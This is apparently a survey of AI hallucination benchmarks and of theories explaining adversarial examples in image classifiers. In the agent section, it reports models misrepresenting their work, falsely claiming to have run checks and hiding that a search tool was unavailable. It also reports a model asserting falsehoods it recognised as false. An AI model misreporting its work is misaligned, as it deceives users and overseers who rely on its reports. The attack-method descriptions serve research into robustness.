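| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% |

Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so the two versions are not directly comparable. Within version 1.1, Fable 5.1 gives nine more right answers per 100 questions than Gemini 4 Carbon, and more than four times as many wrong ones. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but its net score is outside the top three, which implies it answers fewer than half the questions correctly.

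Error rates are far lower in ordinary use, because most requests are easier. AIGazine's *GPT-5.2 slashes hallucinations by 40* reports OpenAI's results on prompts modelled on real ChatGPT conversations. A model with web access graded the responses. The rate of incorrect claims was 1.1% for GPT-5 Thinking, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 0.8% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, but 5.8% of GPT-5.2 Thinking's responses contained at least one major error.

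OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests of the September 2026 model on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. Astra made substantially fewer errors on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that such a sample overstates everyday error rates. The sample may also make a new model look better than it is, because the conversations were selected for older models' errors. In Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy say the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations.

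Scores depend a good deal on test conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a net score of 57 on the public AA-Omniscience questions for Claude Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 at about the same time and got 43. Fable 5.1 passes some questions to a weaker model when a safeguard blocks them, which may account for part of the difference. A gap of a few points between two companies' models therefore means little unless the same people tested both.

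### Changes between successive models

Comparing a model with its successor is more informative, especially when accuracy and the hallucination rate do not change together. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro, and Artificial Analysis gives the accuracy of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. The figures for Astra come from Artificial Analysis (2026) and those for Mythos 5.1 from Anthropic.

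| Change | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro | Rose | Stayed at 88% |
| Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% to 55% | 88% to 50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra | Rose by 4 points | 92% to 51% |
| Claude Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 | Rose | Rose, with fewer abstentions |

Gemini 3 Pro had more knowledge than its predecessor but was just as likely to guess when it lacked the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro had about the same knowledge as Gemini 3 Pro and guessed much less. Astra had more knowledge and also guessed less, and guessing less accounted for most of its reduction in wrong answers. Mythos 5.1 gave more right answers and more wrong ones than Mythos 5, and its net score was slightly lower, within the margin of error. OpenAI's o3 showed a similar pattern in 2025. Candid.Technology's *OpenAI report claims its latest models hallucinate more* reported that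 o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, twice as often as o1, but also made a larger number of accurate claims.

### Rare facts and search

The statistical theory predicts that a base model will get wrong at least roughly the singleton share of arbitrary facts. Checking this on a commercial model would require counting how often each fact appears in its training text, which developers keep private. The bound applies to models that match their training text, but Gemini 4 Carbon abstains on many questions, so its 5% rate of wrong answers does not refute the prediction. Carbon failed to give a right answer to 41% of questions. That figure is a better measure of what it lacks, but nobody can say how many of those facts were singletons.

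Controlled experiments do support the general direction. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, even the larger model usually failed on people who rarely appeared in the training data.

ECLeKTic offers a rough test on a commercial model. It takes facts from articles that exist in only one language's Wikipedia and asks about them in other languages. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of an Anthropic system card, Claude Mythos Preview was wrong on 12.1% of these questions and unsure on 55.2%, which leaves 32.7% right. This is poor recall for a leading model, as a theory of rare facts would suggest. But the facts were probably in the training text, perhaps many times in one language. If so, some of the failures must come from retrieving a fact across languages, which missing mass does not describe.

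Both the statistical theory and the memory theory predict that looking facts up should help, since a search supplies what the training text left out or the weights could not hold. Google's FACTS benchmark tests models with search and from memory. The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth* lists these accuracies:

| Model | With search | From memory | Difference |
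|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.8% | 76.4% | 7.4 points |
| GPT-5 | 77.7% | 55.8% | 21.9 points |

The difference is larger for the model that recalled less, as one would expect if search were filling gaps in knowledge. But the two tests use different questions, so the differences do not measure the effect of search alone. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro made 55% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the test with search and 35% fewer on the test from memory. The older model's error rate, calculated from the accuracies, was about 36% on each test. Gemini 3 Pro still failed about one question in six with search, so access to the facts does not guarantee a correct answer.

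### Model size

Larger models recall more, as the memory theory predicts, but they do not reliably make fewer false statements. In the first AA-Omniscience results (Artificial Analysis, 2025), the larger models had the most knowledge, but the small Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate. By September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, with about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* describes a model that knew more than its peers but acknowledged ignorance less often. More capable models do not always hallucinate more, though. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes Claude Opus 5 as more prone to hallucination than the higher-tier Fable 5.

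Guo and Li's theorem allows a small model to have almost no hallucinations, because rejecting nearly every statement takes very little memory. They also argue that training with log-loss favours confident errors over forgetting, which is harder to reconcile with MiniCPM5-1B. Later training probably changed how that model responds when it cannot recall a fact.

The two Gemini models test this more directly. In Guo and Li's optimal solution, no confidence threshold can remove the falsehoods without also removing the facts. Gemini 3 Pro gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 22, while right answers fell by only one per 100. If a memory limit of this kind had caused most of the errors, abstaining to avoid them should also have removed far more right answers. The comparison suggests that a better rule for abstaining could have prevented many of Gemini 3 Pro's errors,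 though it is not decisive because Google may have changed much else between the two models.

### Incentives

The same comparison supports the incentive argument. Suppose that the two Gemini models differ only in their readiness to guess. About 17 answers per 100 questions then disappeared, of which one had been right, so the abandoned guesses had a success rate of about 6%. Under right-or-wrong grading, each such guess is worth 0.06 points on average. Under the AA-Omniscience net score, which deducts a point for every error, it is worth

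0.06 − 0.94 = −0.88 points.

Since Artificial Analysis began publishing the score in November 2025, hallucination rates have fallen sharply at Google and OpenAI, as the argument predicts.

The timing is uneven, however. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both appeared after the benchmark and had rates of 86% and 92%, and Anthropic's newer model abstained less than its predecessor. OpenAI also attributes Astra's improved alignment to changes throughout training, from the pretraining data to the grading in reinforcement learning. A proper test would be to train two copies of one model that differ only in the penalty for errors. Even without that test, it is clear that the rate can change a great deal without a matching change in knowledge, which is strong evidence that no particular rate is inevitable.

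### Errors about facts the model was given

Models also hallucinate when the relevant facts are in the prompt. On the grounding test in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which measures fidelity to a supplied document, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%. Some of the remaining 31% may be answers that lost marks for failing to address the request. But neither missing mass nor limited memory for facts in the weights can explain why a model contradicts a document in its prompt.

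Agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, also invent reports of their own work. OpenAI tested this with coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading final reports, such as claims to have run checks that never took place. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In a simpler test, OpenAI gave the models a task that would normally need a search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final message didn't disclose this. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to disclose it ten times as often as Astra. Both tests omitted the standard instructions that OpenAI's products use to discourage such behaviour, so the results compare the models but do not estimate how often users encounter it.

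The incentive argument also applies to these cases, because a grader that sees only the final message may reward a false claim of success. OpenAI therefore classifies them as deception, not hallucination. Alternatively, the model may be losing track of a long record of its actions. The ratios do not show which explanation is correct.

Anthropic uses AI investigators to test each model in about 4,100 simulated sessions and scores the transcripts. Mythos 5.1 misrepresented files, tool outputs and earlier messages significantly less than previous models, and it made fewer false claims to have completed a task. But it gave more wrong answers to closed-book questions than Mythos 5. It was also more willing to assert falsehoods when instructed to, including that the moon landing was faked, which it recognised as false in its written reasoning. If all these errors had one cause, they should tend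 to rise and fall together, but here they moved in opposite directions.

Miscounting letters is a different kind of error, because a model can avoid it by spelling the word out first, without any new facts about the world. The general reduction by Kalai and colleagues covers such errors but does not predict which tasks a given model will handle poorly.

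## Explanations of adversarial examples from high-dimensional geometry

The oldest explanations of why a faint change to an image's pixels can alter a network's label are based on the geometry of the space of possible images. Missing facts and limited memory can't explain the altered label, because a photograph of a panda, for example, contains everything the network needs to label it correctly. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, and distances behave very differently in 150,528 dimensions than in three.

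### The ostriches and the panda

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change r, measured by ℓ2 length, that would make a network give an image x a label of their choice. They kept every pixel value of x + r within its permitted range. For every image and network they tried, they found a barely visible change that worked. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs as ostriches.

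Random noise reduces a network's accuracy far less than deliberate changes do. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced a network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise sixteen times as large made the digits hardly readable to a person, yet the network still labeled about half of them correctly.

The errors also carried over between networks, so they were not accidents of one training run. Digits altered to fool a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also fooled a network with layers of 100 units 20% of the time, while somewhat larger random noise never fooled it. Some altered digits even fooled networks trained on entirely different images.

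Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors lie in "pockets" that random sampling almost never hits, even though there is one close to every image. They compared these pockets to the rational numbers. A number picked at random is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The analogy shows that such an arrangement is possible, but not why training would produce it.

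A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy offered a simpler explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) and demonstrated it with the panda. They raised or lowered each value in the photograph by 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record. The network, GoogLeNet, then labelled the panda a gibbon.

### Many small changes that add up

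Consider a linear classifier, which multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results to get a score w · x. If an attacker adds a change η to the input, the score becomes

w · (x + η) = w · x + w · η.

Suppose the attacker may move each value by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to move every value in the direction given by the sign of its weight, so that all the contributions to w · η have the same sign. If the weights have an average size of m, the score then moves by εmn. With 150,528 values, weights of size 0.01 and a change of 0.007 per value, this is

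150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 10.5.

If the attacker picks the signs at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the score typically moves by only

√150,528 × 0.01 × 0.007 ≈ 0.03.

The deliberate change is about 388 times as effective as noise of the same size, and this factor, √n, grows with the number of pixels.

Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that engineers choose nearly linear units because they are easier to train. They therefore treated the loss J as linear near the image and used the change

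η = ε sign(∇ₓJ).

This is the fast gradient sign method, and it takes a single gradient calculation. On images of digits, with ε = 0.25, it raised one network's error rate to 89.4%, and the network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. The success of such a simple attack is good evidence for something like the linear argument. The argument also explains why training on random noise gives little protection against the attack. A network of the same kind, trained on digits with random changes of ±ε, still had an error rate of 86.2% under attack.

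### Objections to the linear explanation

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, point out that the score w · x can grow with the number of pixels, just as the attacker's effect on it can. If a larger image multiplies both by 50, the attacker gains nothing. They trained linear classifiers to tell 3s from 7s at two resolutions, 28 × 28 and 200 × 200. To fool the classifiers on 99% of the digits, they needed changes of length 4.6 at the lower resolution and 31 at the higher, a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases.

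This objection holds when the extra pixels repeat the same signal, as they do in an enlarged picture. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin note in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability* that if the weights and the pixels are unrelated, the score stays small compared with the lengths of w and x. A small change aligned with the weights can then reverse the score's sign. Whether the objection holds therefore depends on how much of the evidence for the right label grows with the number of pixels.

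Tanay and Griffin also showed that linearity and high dimension are not enough to produce adversarial examples, by constructing a high-dimensional linear problem that has none. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right half evenly. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half grey, and then a person would no longer be sure of the class either.

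Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, tested the linear explanation directly. A ReLU network is made up of linear pieces, and they computed exactly where each piece ends along the straight line from an image to its adversarial version. If the linear explanation were literally true, both images would lie on the same piece. The line crossed many pieces, usually more than a line in a random direction did. Gradients along the line differed from the gradient at the original image by more than 250% on average. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer pieces along such lines than ordinary networks, so they were more linear.

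This refutes the claim that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Thousands of tiny changes can still add up in a nonlinear network, because an attacker can recalculate the gradient after each small step.

### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. A classifier's boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but it also extends outside it, where training barely constrains its direction. The boundary can therefore tilt until it lies very close to the data without causing many errors. An extreme case is a classifier that computes the sign of x₁ + 100x₂ on data where x₂ is always 0.

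They calculate how few labels change when the boundary tilts. Suppose the data have a variance of 1 in a useful direction and 0.000001 in another, and the boundary tilts towards the low-variance direction from 9° to 81°. The tilt changes the labels of only 0.2% of the points. But the distance from a typical point to the boundary is proportional to the cosine of the angle, so the boundary is now more than six times closer. At 89° it would be 57 times closer, and about 1.8% of the labels would change.

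On this account, strong adversarial examples are a symptom of overfitting, and proper regularisation should prevent them. The evidence for this is mixed. In Szegedy and colleagues' experiments with linear classifiers, much stronger regularisation raised the per-pixel change needed to fool the classifier from 0.062 to 0.14, but also raised test error from 7.4% to 20%. Goodfellow and colleagues found that standard measures such as dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not make deep networks significantly less vulnerable. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that training on adversarial examples removes the tilt, which ordinary regularisation fails to do.

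Boundary tilting explains more than the linear argument, because it identifies which classifiers are vulnerable. But nobody can use it to predict how far a deep network's boundary will tilt, and Tanay and Griffin worked out the mathematics only for linear classifiers.

### Concentration of measure

Another group of explanations needs no assumption about the shape of the boundary. They rest on concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional volume to gather in places that seem thin. Bastounis and colleagues illustrate it with a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, on which every point is equally likely. The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so the average of x₁² is 1/n. A positive quantity exceeds any level a with a probability of at most its average divided by a, which gives

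P(x₁² ≥ 1/√n) ≤ (1/n) / (1/√n) = 1/√n.

For n = 150,528, at least 99.7% of the points lie within 0.051 of the equator, where x₁ = 0. Almost all inputs are therefore close to the boundary of a classifier that separates the northern hemisphere from the southern, even if it makes no errors. But crossing the equator also changes the correct label, so the nearby points on the other side are adversarial only under the definition that counts any change of prediction.

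A stronger version concerns the classifier's errors. Let E be the set of points on the sphere that it gets wrong. As *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one* (2019) explains, among all sets of a given size, the one whose neighbourhood covers the least of the sphere is a cap, like the region around a pole. In high dimensions, x₁ is close to normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1/√n, so a cap containing 1% of the sphere begins about 2.33/√n from the equator. However the errors are arranged, the average distance to the nearest one is at most about

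2.33/√150,528 ≈ 0.006.

If the error rate is one in a million, the limit is 4.75/√n, or about 0.012. Cutting the error rate 10,000-fold, from 1% to this level, only roughly doubles the limit on the distance.

The same thing happens with strings of bits. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) cites a proof that an attacker who can change a number of bits proportional to √n, where n is the length of the string, can raise the error rate from 1% to 50%. For random strings of 10,000 bits, changing about 116 bits is enough.

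### The concentric spheres

In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues looked for this effect in networks trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. The spheres had radii of 1 and 1.3, and Nagarajan and Kolter later used the same task with different radii. The attacker could move a point only along its own sphere, so the correct label never changed.

According to *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018), in more than about 60 dimensions an attacker could find points that the network confidently got wrong, even if the network had made no errors on a huge validation set. The cap calculation makes this less surprising. If the true error rate on the inner sphere is one in a million, then in 500 dimensions the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.21, while two random points on that sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

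However, a classifier can solve this problem perfectly by comparing the input's distance from the centre with 1.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) presents a method that learns an almost perfectly robust classifier from a modest amount of data. It also explains why the common method of copying the nearest training example's label fails on the outer sphere. Two points on that sphere are typically 1.84 apart, but a point on it is only about 1.64 from a point on the inner sphere. High dimension therefore does not make errors unavoidable, but once a classifier makes some, almost every point is close to one.

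### Theorems that cover every classifier

The argument about the spheres applies only to a classifier with a nonzero error rate. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes theorems of that kind from stronger ones that apply even to a classifier with no test error.

In *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, Shafahi and colleagues prove results that hold for a classifier boundary of any shape. They assume that each class spreads over a sphere, or over the cube of all possible images, without concentrating too much in any small region. A class that takes up enough space comes close to the boundary almost everywhere, so most of its points are either misclassified or a short distance from a point with a different label.

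Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, instead assume that a smooth function turns a vector z of d random, normally distributed numbers into an image. Suppose a classifier gives one label to half of these images and another to the rest. The normal-distribution version of the cap argument shows that at least 68% of the vectors are within a distance of 1 of a vector whose image gets the other label. A typical vector has length about √d, so with d = 100 a change of 1 is about 10% of its length. If the function never stretches distances by more than a factor L, the image changes by at most L. The theorem does not require L to be small, so it does not guarantee that the change would be too small to notice.

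In other theorems, vulnerability depends on the size of the network. Bastounis and colleagues describe a result in which, for any given network size, there are well-separated data on which every accurate network of that size is unstable, while a larger network is both accurate and stable. They argue that the theory gives a plausible high-level explanation of what researchers observe, but they acknowledge a gap between the proofs and practical computation. That assessment seems fair, because every claim that adversarial examples are inevitable depends on an assumption about how the data spread out or how large the network is, and nobody has shown that these assumptions hold for real photographs at distances too small to see.

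### Networks with random weights

Other work makes assumptions about the network instead of the data. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) considers untrained image networks, whose weights are still random. In the simplest case, reversing the sign of a unit's input reverses the sign of its output. Half of all rotated versions of an input must then give a positive output and half a negative one, so by concentration of measure nearly every version is close to one with the opposite sign. Because the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction, the original input is typical of these versions, and some small change to it very probably reverses the sign of the network's output.

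The proof does not show how to find that change. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that one step of gradient descent finds it with a probability of at least 95%. Their argument has three parts:

- The network's output is at most some constant a.
- The length of its gradient at the input is at least some constant C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

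An attacker who follows the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore lowers a positive output by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, enough to make it negative. For a typical input of N numbers, this distance is proportional to the input's length divided by √N, the same scaling as in the linear argument. When N is 150,528, the distance is 0.26% of the input's length times a constant that depends on the network.

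These theorems show that a network can be vulnerable before it sees any data, so vulnerability does not require flawed data or overfitting. Their bearing on trained networks is less clear. A random network has not learned any correct answers, and training pushes a network's outputs away from zero, so an attacker must change the input more. The third part of the argument also seems to fail after training. The gradient of a random network changes by at most a third of C on the way to the adversarial example, but Sotoudeh and Thakur measured changes of over 250% in trained networks. The results may carry over best to very wide networks in the lazy regime, whose hidden layers hardly change during training, and Daniely cites proofs for some trained networks with two layers. Both theorems also guarantee small changes only for inputs with many numbers at each position, and a colour photograph has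 three.

### The dimension of a network's concepts

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, shift attention from the dimension of the image space to the dimension of the region that a network assigns to a concept. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all images that it places in the class with more than 90% confidence:

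{ x in [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 },

where D is the number of values in an image. To sample this set, they start from an image of pure random noise and repeatedly change it to raise the network's confidence in c, keeping every value between 0 and 1, until the confidence passes 90%. They then estimate the dimension of the samples in two ways.

The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λⱼ is the variance along the j-th principal direction, it is

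(Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ².

With D equal variances the ratio is D, and with variances of 8, 1 and 1 it is only 1.5. The other estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. In d dimensions, the second neighbour is more than 1.1 times as far away as the first with probability 1.1⁻ᵈ, which is 15% for d = 20 and practically zero for d = 500. This method underestimates high dimensions when samples are limited, so Salvatore and colleagues report its results for networks as lower bounds.

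For a standard network trained on CIFAR-10, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour estimate was at least 500. For real photographs of a single class, the figures were about 10 and 20 respectively. CLIP, a model that matches images to descriptions, gave a participation ratio of more than 135,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for real photographs. The result was the same when the description was a meaningless string of letters. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so there are exponentially many images that a network confidently calls a cat and a person would not, a mismatch termed "exponential misalignment".

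They argue that adversarial examples exist because the "cat" region extends in nearly every direction, so every image, including every photograph of a truck, is close to it. In a simplified model where the region is a d-dimensional ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 when d is small to about 50 when d is 3,072. This shows the direction of the effect but not its size, because a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, while the usual limit of 8/255 per value allows a distance of at most 1.74.

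The theory predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional regions that lie further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, and found the same trends on larger images. They also looked at the samples:

| Robust accuracy | Participation ratio | Appearance of the samples |
|---|---|---|
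| 0% | About 3,060 on average | Noise |
| 43% | 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) | Unrecognisable |
| 60% | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) | Recognisable for these two classes |
| 71% | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) | Recognisable for these three classes |

Recognisable animals emerged at low dimension even though none of the networks had been trained to lower it. Even the most robust networks had an average ratio of about 250, 25 times that of photographs.

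There are three reasons for caution. First, the measurements of dimension and distance are not independent. The sampling starts from noise that varies equally in all directions, so if a tiny change is enough to make a network classify the noise as a cat, the finished samples are still nearly pure noise and their ratio must be close to 3,072. Second, robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about test images they classify correctly, so the 90% threshold excludes most ordinary photographs from their regions, which may itself lower the dimension. Third, the correlation does not show the direction of causation, since training for robustness could shrink the regions as a side effect.

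Salvatore and colleagues conclude that no network can become robust unless it lowers the dimension of its regions towards that of photographs. A direct test would be to train a network to have low-dimensional regions and then attack it. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, ran a related test. They trained each layer to control the distances between images of the same class relative to the distances between images of different classes. Their networks resisted attacks better than ordinary networks did. But the networks were small and handled digits and greyscale pictures, and the attacks were random noise and the fast gradient sign method, which are much weaker than current attacks.

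### Why people are not fooled in the same way

A photograph has the same 150,528 values whether a network or a person looks at it. The theorems that cover every classifier also apply to people, because a person's judgement is a rule for labelling images. If the theorems' assumptions held for photographs and their distances were too small to see, invisible changes would make people mistake pandas for gibbons. As far as anyone knows, this doesn't happen, so either the assumptions fail for photographs or the distances are large enough to notice.

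The assumptions behind these geometric explanations probably fail for photographs, because photographs of one class vary mainly in 10 or 20 directions. Points concentrate only weakly near the equator of a sphere with so few dimensions. In 20 dimensions, a cap containing 1% of the points begins about half a radius from the equator. Misclassified natural photographs therefore need not lie close to other natural photographs, and an attacker has to look for errors in directions in which photographs hardly vary.

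The evidence about people has a gap because it comes mostly from changes designed to fool networks. Nobody can calculate the gradient of a person's judgement to design an equally precise attack on people. Salvatore and colleagues therefore claim only that the perturbations that fool networks do not fool humans.

They propose that human concepts have only about 20 dimensions, but they measured photographs, not human judgements. People still recognise a cat when faint noise alters every pixel, so the set of images they call cats extends at least a little way in all 3,072 directions. By definition, a robust network's set must do the same. The important difference is that a standard network's "cat" set, unlike a person's, extends all the way to pure noise.

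Geometry explains why a small change is enough to change a classifier's output if the classifier responds to the wrong directions. It does not explain why trained networks respond to those directions when people apparently do not. That depends on what networks learn from their data, which may include predictive patterns that people do not notice (non-robust features) and features that interfere with each other because they share dimensions (superposition).

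## Explanations of adversarial examples from what networks learn

Training for accuracy favours any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that networks rely on many patterns that people do not notice, and that an attacker can reverse these patterns with a small change to the input. A newer explanation, superposition, concerns how networks store what they learn.

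### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1,

usefulness = E[ y f(x) ]

robust usefulness = E[ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y f(x + δ) ].

Robust usefulness is the same average after an attacker makes the most damaging change to each image. A non-robust feature has positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness.

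Images of just two numbers are enough to see why this matters. Let the first number be y plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and let the second be 0.1y plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The second number is the better guide to the label, with a usefulness of 0.89 against 0.71. But an attacker with a budget of 0.2 can lower its usefulness to −0.89, while the first number's falls only to 0.57. The most accurate linear classifier gives the second number 40 times the weight of the first:

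| Numbers the classifier uses | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 84% | 79% |
| Both | 99% | 9% |

Training for accuracy therefore produces the fragile classifier, even with unlimited data. Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for two normally distributed classes. The more the measure of distance used to limit the attacker differs from the one that matters for telling the classes apart, the more vulnerable the classifier is.

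### Training on images stripped of non-robust features

Nobody can list the non-robust features of real photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues used a network to filter them out. The network had gone through adversarial training, which uses attacked images so that non-robust features stop being useful. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they took an unrelated training image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same activity as x in the network's last hidden layer. They then gave the adjusted image x's label. The adjusted image contains the features that the robust network uses to recognise x, while whatever remains of the unrelated image does not predict the label.

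As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter. They then trained new networks on both sets and tested them on the original test images, with ℓ2 budgets:

| Training images | Training method | Test accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
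| Stripped | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the stripped images produced a fairly robust network, so vulnerability depends on the data as well as the training method. Networks with a different architecture gave the same results, which makes it unlikely that the images merely encoded the filter's weights.

But the stripping is far from complete. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a budget of 8/255 per pixel value, which allows a change up to 3.5 times as long as the larger budget in the table allows. Robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They conclude that the stripped images still contain non-robust features.

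### Training on images that look mislabelled

For their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues picked a new class for each training image and changed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class. The ℓ2 budget was 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for the larger ImageNet photographs. They then labelled each changed image with its new class. To a person, the result is a set of normal photographs with wrong labels. They trained new networks on these images and tested them on unmodified photographs with the correct labels:

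| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine broad classes from ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The accuracy of 43.7% means that the changes contained patterns that also occur in unmodified photographs and predict the right class there. If the changes were meaningless quirks of the attacked network, the only pattern to learn from the next-class set would be the visible one, that things that look like cats belong to the class after "cat". A network that learned this perfectly would get every test image wrong.

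Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found a loophole in the random-label version. For example, a visible feature might be +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker might be able to move it by 0.1. Random labels make the feature useless at first, but the attack then raises it slightly in every image labelled "cat", and a new network can learn from that difference. A linear classifier that used only provably robust features reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set this way, when guessing would give 10%. The next-class version avoids this loophole because the visible feature still strongly indicates the original class. Goh's classifier got only 6.8% there, so that version's 43.7% is the better evidence even though it is the lower figure.

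The formal definition of a non-robust feature is also too broad. Goh points out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019) that it includes mixtures of a visible, useful feature with a meaningless one that attackers can easily change. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), but note that such mixtures cannot explain the next-class result, because an attack would change only the meaningless part and the new network would learn to link the visible part to the wrong class.

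### Attacks that use no shared features

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks that this explanation does not cover. The usual attack, projected gradient descent, repeatedly follows the gradient towards a chosen wrong class while staying within the budget. Nakkiran's version also keeps ten other networks right about the image, by minimising

target network's loss on the wrong class + average loss of the ten others on the right class.

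With a budget of 8/255, the two attacks compare as follows. The last column repeats the next-class experiment with images from each attack.

| Attack | Success on the target network | Success on a newly trained network | Accuracy after next-class training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected gradient descent | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran constructed attacks that fool the target network but almost never fool another one, and called them bugs. A new network trained on these attacks learns nothing useful about real photographs.

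A network can also be fragile when the data contain no brittle patterns. Nakkiran generated images that were all black or all white, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But a network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels classified almost every test image differently after a change of 0.01. The network was still robust after a single pass through the data, so overfitting made it fragile, much as in Tanay and Griffin's account.

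Engstrom and colleagues agree that bugs exist. They claim only that fixing these bugs will not make networks robust as long as useful non-robust features remain, which seems right.

Crawford and colleagues tried to measure how common each kind is. They compared how four other networks, trained in the same way, responded to an image before and after an attack. If those responses barely changed, they counted the attack as a bug. When attacks could change the image only slightly, a sizeable share of the successful ones on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks were bugs. When larger changes were allowed, most used shared features. Bugs are also easy to disrupt. After random cropping, rotation and colour changes, the target network returned to the right label for 86% of attacks designed not to transfer, whereas 95% of ordinary attacks still worked. Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds probably lie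 on a continuum.

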